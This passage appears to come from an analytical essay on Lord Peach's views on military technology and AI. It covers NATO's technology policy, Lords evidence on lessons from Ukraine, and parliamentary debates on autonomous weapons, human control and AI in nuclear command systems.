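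There is little evidence that the talks achieved much. The only agreement NATO reported was that the two men would keep using the channel. By May 2021 Russia had still not answered an offer to hold a meeting of the NATO-Russia Council, the main political forum between the two sides. Peach's successor, Admiral Rob Bauer, told Dometeit (2025), in *The Chinese President is the only person who can stop the war*, that he tried to reach Gerasimov four times but never had a proper conversation with him. The first time, Gerasimov replied that he was busy with the "special military operation", Russia's name for its invasion of Ukraine. Bauer made another attempt after what turned out to be a Ukrainian air defence missile killed two civilians in Poland. He said such contacts exist so that each side can check whether an incident was a technical error before it starts a war.

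The kind of military relationship that Peach had called "load-bearing" in 2018 failed here under the greatest strain. But Bauer added that Gerasimov did speak to the military chiefs of the United States, France and Britain. Bauer saw this as a Russian attempt to influence countries one by one, and he may well be right. Those are also the three NATO members with nuclear weapons, so the military contacts that would matter most in a nuclear crisis had not stopped completely.

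### Peach's part in NATO's technology policy

NATO's leaders and defence ministers, rather than the Military Committee, made the alliance's main decisions on AI. In December 2019, three weeks after the Washington interview, the leaders agreed a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies in seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. NATO's *Innovation and technology* says the roadmap was meant to structure the alliance's work and help allies think through the consequences, including for deterrence. Defence ministers endorsed a strategy for these areas in February 2021. Its aims were to encourage the adoption of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to protect them from rivals.

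Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană, a civilian, chaired the Innovation Board, which coordinates this work across NATO. In September 2020 the board met 12 outside experts whom Stoltenberg had appointed to advise on new technology. According to NATO (2020), they urged the alliance to rethink how it dealt with companies outside the defence industry and to develop strong ethical principles. Peach had made a similar point about small companies ten months earlier, but many other people were making it too, so the similarity does not show that he influenced the experts.

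Geoană also said far more about AI in public. In a speech to a Berlin conference that month, which NATO published, he warned of a new "Sputnik Moment" in which non-Western powers might overtake the West. He said NATO was ready to put "the hard ethical questions" on the table and called for international rules on new technologies. The *Defense Daily* reporter had asked Peach about similar issues.

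Peach's role in military planning is better documented. The committee adopted a new NATO Military Strategy in 2019, and two concepts followed from it. One covers how to deter and defend against current threats with existing forces. The other, the Warfighting Capstone Concept, covers how NATO should develop its forces over the next twenty years. After a meeting in January 2020, Peach (2020) reported "very strong support" for both among the chiefs. He put them on the agenda again that September, and in January 2021 he asked the chiefs to approve the Warfighting Capstone Concept. Peach (2021) then announced that the committee's advice on both concepts would go to political leaders.

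The supreme commanders, General Tod Wolters and General André Lanata, led the drafting of the two documents. Peach did not write either one, but he guided both through a committee of about thirty countries. He told the chiefs that they themselves had directed the work on the longer-term concept. The details were classified, so his statements do not show how much of either paper is about AI.

He may have had more influence on AI through Lanata's command in Norfolk, which takes guidance from the Military Committee and ran the workshops he described in Washington. But his public statements record no guidance on AI. In his summary of the January 2020 meeting, the chiefs' first after the leaders agreed the roadmap, he said that the chiefs had discussed the leaders' decisions, but he did not mention technology. Garamone reported in *Military Committee Enthusiastically Welcomes NATO 2030 Proposals*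 that the committee welcomed Stoltenberg's proposals in May 2021. That agenda included what became an accelerator for start-ups and a €1 billion innovation fund. The committee's role was to support Stoltenberg's initiative.

### NATO's AI policy since 2021

NATO adopted its first AI strategy later in 2021, after Peach had left, with six principles for responsible use that include reliability and accountability. In its July 2024 revision, NATO said it was vital to use tools such as generative AI "as soon as possible", but also called the safety concerns significant and planned a shared system for testing. By July 2026 the allies were "adopting powerful AI models", according to NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026). They no longer agree on how carefully to do so. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) finds that Washington now puts speed ahead of many of the concerns behind the original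 strategy. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear use more likely, but that its speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation. Kunertova recommends that allies agree in advance what would trigger a response and give commanders authority to act when time is short. That would avoid paralysis, but allies would have to make some of the hardest political decisions before they knew the facts of the crisis.

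## Evidence and speeches in the House of Lords, 2023 to 2026

Peach sits in the Lords as a crossbencher, a member who takes no party's whip, and has been free to speak for himself again since his first speech there in January 2023. He gave his fullest account of technology in these years as a witness to the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, which asked him on the morning of 1 May 2024 what Britain should learn from the war in Ukraine. He appeared with Nick Childs, a naval specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and their answers are in the committee's *Implications of the war in Ukraine for UK Defence* (2024). Peach discussed jamming, drones, missiles and factories, but did not mention AI.

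### Lessons from the war in Ukraine

Peach started with control of the air, which means being able to fly where you need to and stop the enemy from doing so. Ukraine was having to fight without it, and he said the enduring lesson for Britain was that fighting this way is "a folly". British forces had run into similar problems in the Second World War and the Falklands, but he thought modern technology had made the consequences more serious. He also warned that a future aircraft so complex that it "can only operate off one perfect runway" might be the wrong answer, presumably because an enemy with missiles will aim at the runway. He admired Finland and Sweden, NATO's newest members, whose air forces practise flying from motorways.

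He then turned to electronic warfare, the field he had once directed. He said the region around the battles was the "densest, most complex and dangerous electronic operating environment" anyone had seen. Nobody had seriously contested Britain's use of radio and radar in its expeditionary campaigns, so its forces had neglected electronic warfare while Russia kept investing in it. Jamming also spreads beyond its target and can affect civilian aircraft and ships. Lord Soames asked whether Britain could suppress Russian air defences in a war. Peach assured him that all three services had the skills they needed and that the main question was integrating them, but he said the details were classified, so outsiders cannot check this.

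Peach also praised Ukraine for replacing "enormous headquarters" with small groups that had the authority to call in artillery and other fire themselves. He compared this to *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of telling a local commander what to achieve and letting him decide how. Peach used the word "autonomous" only once that morning, to refer to soldiers. Childs connected this style of command to jamming when he said that forces must relearn how to operate "with the lights out". A unit that already knows its aim doesn't have to wait for orders, so it can carry on after the enemy cuts its radio link.

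When Peach brought up drones, some way into the session, he was more interested in how fast a country can make them than in the machines themselves. He thought earlier defence reviews contained too little about mass, meaning the quantity of people, weapons and stocks that a force can bring to a war and replace. In his view, Ukraine showed that a country under threat has to generate mass quickly, and cheap drones were changing how to do it. He wanted Britain to learn to "manufacture fast and deploy rapidly".

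Peach said that techniques and equipment in the air war had to change "almost monthly" to keep up with the threat. He recalled that by the end of the Falklands war, virtually nothing Britain had deployed was doing exactly what it was bought for. Forces therefore need to modify equipment close to the fighting, with civilians and contractors beside them, because equipment sent across the globe for weeks of work may come back too late.

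Peach also said that Britain should stop closing production lines once they have filled an order. Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, asked why a Russian artillery shell cost about $600 and a Western one $6,000. Peach suggested that Russia had probably made the same shell for years, while Western countries kept changing theirs and ordered short runs from lines that had gone idle.

This answer is hard to reconcile with monthly adaptation. Long production runs are cheap because the product stays the same, and Peach blamed "a culture of modification" for part of the Western cost. Manufacturers could do both by keeping a drone's body and motor unchanged while updating its radio and software, though Peach did not propose this. Childs saw another danger, that defence ministries would keep adding features to uncrewed systems until these cost nearly as much as crewed ones.

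Childs was also more cautious than Peach about applying the lessons of Ukraine elsewhere. Ukraine had driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and explosive boats, but in a closed sea and against a fleet that had been strangely slow to adapt. He expected the Royal Navy to do better, at least until it faced such weapons in very large numbers. "This is the new way," Peach said, adding that Britain should not keep thinking that the world would "snap back to the way it was".

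### "Fail fast" and the testing of autonomous weapons

Peach twice told the committee to experiment and "fail fast", which usually means trying ideas early and dropping the bad ones before they take up years and money. He wanted larger companies to have to work with start-ups. He cited the Battle of Britain as a precedent, saying that small and medium businesses had won it, "and not Air Ministry specifications". That oversimplifies, since the Air Ministry also paid for the radar stations used to direct the fighters.

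When the chair asked whether small firms had enough incentive to take risks, Peach replied partly that regulators needed to be "part of the solution" and must not "regulate us out of innovation". He did not say which regulators or rules he meant. He complained that Britain knows what works and then has "a habit of researching it again and again", and described the Ukrainian way as "if it works, it works". Later, while discussing nuclear skills, he suggested that regulators should recruit people who had done the work as well as people who taught it. This was a better idea than the complaint, because an inspector with experience is more likely to know which checks matter.

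Nobody asked Peach how his evidence applied to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and he did not raise them. The question comes from reading his evidence alongside *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems that another Lords committee published at the end of 2023. The House debated that report on 19 April 2024, twelve days before Peach gave evidence, and he did not speak (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

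Lord Lisvane, who chaired the inquiry, told the House that the government should ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. He said control over its deployment mattered most, both to keep a human morally responsible and to comply with the laws of war. The committee also wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons, an international agreement on them, and a procurement system with expertise in software and data. The committee said in the House of Lords' *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* that Britain should use the technology where it brings an advantage, "but not at unacceptable cost to the UK's moral principles".

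Ministers accepted the principle of human control but rejected the proposed treaty and the proposed definition of autonomous weapons. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister, argued that hostile states could exploit a definition to restrict responsible countries' research, and called a swift treaty "a gift to our adversaries". He promised "context-appropriate human involvement", which would vary between systems. Some variation is sensible. Lord Hamilton gave the example of Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, where waiting for a sailor's approval might lose the ship. But Minto also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and it is hard to hold the government to that without a definition of such weapons.

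Earl Attlee made the argument that bears most directly on Peach's lessons. Both sides in Ukraine jam the link between drones and their operators. Attlee said that a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones find and attack targets alone if they could, because jamming would otherwise make them useless. Peach described the same jamming and wanted drones in large numbers, and both points strengthen the case for letting drones attack without an operator. His own answer to a broken link was to trust the people at the other end, which does not help when the link is to a drone.

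Attlee nevertheless thought Britain should not go willingly in this direction. He gave the example of a drone that finds an enemy battalion with its armoured vehicles parked in a tight square in the open, while the crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer who had read that enemy morale was cracking would see that the unit had given up, but the drone might detect only tanks.

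"Fail fast" is good advice when a failure does little harm and is easy to notice. If a new drone loses its signal and drops into a field, its makers lose one drone and learn from it. Attlee's drone would fail by killing men who had surrendered, and if the enemy had jammed its link, its own side might not find out. Monthly changes add to the difficulty because a trial covers only the version tested. New targeting software may behave differently, so somebody has to test it again or accept not knowing how it will behave. The committee had asked for testing against "all possible scenarios", but the Earl of Erroll pointed out that this is impossible because enemies tend to find options nobody expected.

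Peach objected to doing the same research twice, not to testing. His formula for the Ukrainian method, "test, deploy and employ", put testing first. He was probably right about most parts of a drone, since a maker can change the battery or the propeller after a few test flights. But the part that chooses targets needs repeated trials, including trials against people trying to fool it, and regulators who approved it without them would be failing at their job. Minto said the ministry already had effective procedures for new weapons and would update them as it brought in AI.

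Lord Houghton, Peach's predecessor as Chief of the Defence Staff, has called for both speed and control. He sat on the committee that wrote *Proceed with Caution* and told the House that protecting "the pre-eminence of human agency" was perhaps its most important finding. In the same speech he asked ministers not to let "undue caution" hold up progress. When members questioned Peach on 1 May, Houghton asked how to make the defence industry more agile, and neither man mentioned AI.

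The committee took its firmest position on nuclear weapons. Lisvane said that international agreement should include a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. He granted that machine learning might improve early warning and help defend these systems against hackers, but he also cited the loss of decision time, the chance that an enemy would corrupt the data, and the risk that officers would mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. The government promised to keep humans in control but would not commit to removing AI altogether. Peach had unusual experience of this subject, having once led a nuclear strike wing.

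### Speeches and questions in the chamber

Peach's maiden speech, on 26 January 2023, was about the resilience of the armed forces. He welcomed innovation but said that technology "is not a substitute for the Armed Forces". He saw it as an addition to the mass, motivated people, equipment and sense of purpose that they need anyway. He emphasised logistics most. His one technical proposal was that Britain should build a secure command and control network for the UK-led Joint Expeditionary Force. Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech* (2024) has the text of this speech and of the two longer ones that followed.

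In November 2023, a few weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel, Peach spoke of an "era of concurrency", in which wars and crises overlap. He saw new technology "in violent application" in Ukraine and Gaza, but drew an older conclusion: "After almost 50 years of military service, I can say that mass matters." Speaking about the war in the Middle East, he also called on everyone to work on "deterrence and de-escalation" while remaining ready to respond. He did not say how a government should de-escalate, or whether new weapons make it harder.

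Peach's only known remark on AI in the chamber came on 25 July 2024, three weeks after the general election. He said that space and AI were no longer far off, that "they are reality", and that Britain needed a strategy for both. He credited the point to Lord Craig of Radley, who had spoken earlier. The request was slightly odd because the Ministry of Defence had published an AI strategy in June 2022. Peach may have wanted the new government to write its own, or one that went beyond defence. He did not indicate what it should contain, and went on to discuss reserves and the Finnish and Swedish model of total defence, which prepares civilians as well as soldiers for war.

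Later in the same speech he said that Britain needed "to raise the nuclear IQ in our country" and so bring more focus to nuclear deterrence. He did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean that too few people, in or out of government, still understand how deterrence works, which is plausible thirty years after the Cold War. He may also have had skills in mind, because in May he had told the committee that the nuclear programmes needed more schools teaching physics and more universities teaching nuclear science. He discussed both AI and nuclear deterrence in this short speech but did not connect them.

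By 2026 Peach was urging speed. On 13 April, during questions about clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, he asked whether Britain should be even faster in adopting "the new technology that we know we need". Lord Coaker, the defence minister, fully agreed and described a visit to small drone companies in Plymouth. He called Peach "a big advocate" of such work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Peach debates involving the Ministry of Defence during the 2024 Parliament*, but made no commitment. Peach named no technology and, by saying "that we know we need", passed over the difficulty of deciding what to buy.

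A month earlier, during a question about Iranian cyber attacks, he had told ministers that Iran was "a sophisticated actor" that worked closely with Russia, and that Britain should strengthen its "national security narrative for the whole country" (Parallel Parliament, *1 Lord Peach debates involving the Cabinet Office*).

He has also joined the National Resilience Committee, a Lords inquiry into how well the country would withstand a shock. At its hearing on 16 April, witnesses discussed AI and hacking at length. Oliver Neuberger of the consultancy Accenture said that AI lets attackers research their targets automatically and go after every employee of an organisation at once. Michael Brunton-Spall, a government cyber official, described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model took control of a deliberately vulnerable simulated network. Peach asked whether government had the right structure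 and funding for a changing threat, and whether it could keep cyber specialists when private firms paid more. Brunton-Spall called this "a day-to-day concern" (National Resilience Committee, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Peach had worried about the same shortage when he ran the armed forces.

His later questions to witnesses were also about organisation. In May he asked two generals how the strategic defence review would enlarge the reserves, and said the public needed to hear about the threats "with absolute clarity" (National Resilience Committee (2026)). In July he described a small war game whose players were sure that supply chains would hold. They accepted the risks only after the scenario had become "incredibly favourable to Russia" (National Resilience Committee (2026)).

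### Lord Craig, Lord Stirrup and the debates on AI

Parallel Parliament and Westminster Brief's *Lord Peach* together list thirteen occasions on which Peach spoke in the chamber from January 2023 to 20 July 2026. Several were about the Balkans, where he was the prime minister's envoy until 2025, and none was a debate on AI. The Lords held a long AI debate on 5 June 2026, in which the Archbishop of Canterbury asked what the technology was doing to human relationships, work and warfare (Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026)). Westminster Brief has no entry for Peach that day, so he appears not to have taken part. Baroness Helic, a colleague on the resilience committee, warned in the debate that autonomous weapons might matter as much as the arrival of nuclear weapons while being far cheaper to copy. Peach spoke six days later in a debate on Bosnia that Helic had secured.

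Lord Craig, who like Peach is a retired air force officer and former Chief of the Defence Staff, did speak on 5 June. He compared AI with the jet engine, arguing that jets had compressed geography and AI was compressing decision-making, as Langford (2026) reported in *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns*. The comparison is relevant to both sides of the argument about AI, because speed helps a headquarters in battle but is a danger to a government judging a nuclear warning. Peach had borrowed from Craig two years earlier to say that AI was real, but he has not taken up Craig's point about its effect on decisions.

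Peach is closer to Lord Stirrup, a third airman who held the same post. In January 2026 Stirrup complained that the United States and China were "working at pace to leverage AI in military capability" while British technology companies were "in despair at the lack of progress". He asked whether this was the "valley of death", the gap in which a promising prototype fails for lack of a contract. Lord Leong, for the government, agreed and pointed to a £500 million unit that backs British AI start-ups, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Investment can sustain a start-up for a while, but Leong did not address Stirrup's question about why the armed forces were not buying what start-ups made.

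Some evidence supports Stirrup. In April 2024 Minto cited about 250 defence AI projects under way or about to start, and more than £54 million spent on AI research in a year. Two years later the head of the armed forces still called military uses of AI small in scale and partly experimental. Peach would surely agree with Stirrup, since he said in 2017 that Britain was not at the forefront of adopting AI. But Stirrup named the technology and the countries that were ahead, while Peach named neither in his question three months later.

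In his known speeches, questions and evidence in the Lords, Peach does not argue that AI makes nuclear escalation more or less likely, and he neither calls for nor opposes limits on AI in nuclear systems. He also does not say who should approve an autonomous weapon before it enters service. Lord Houghton put that question to the government in July 2026, in an exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister replied that the Ministry of Defence had issued guidance on where humans should be involved in decisions, but could not recall the document's name and promised to write to Houghton.
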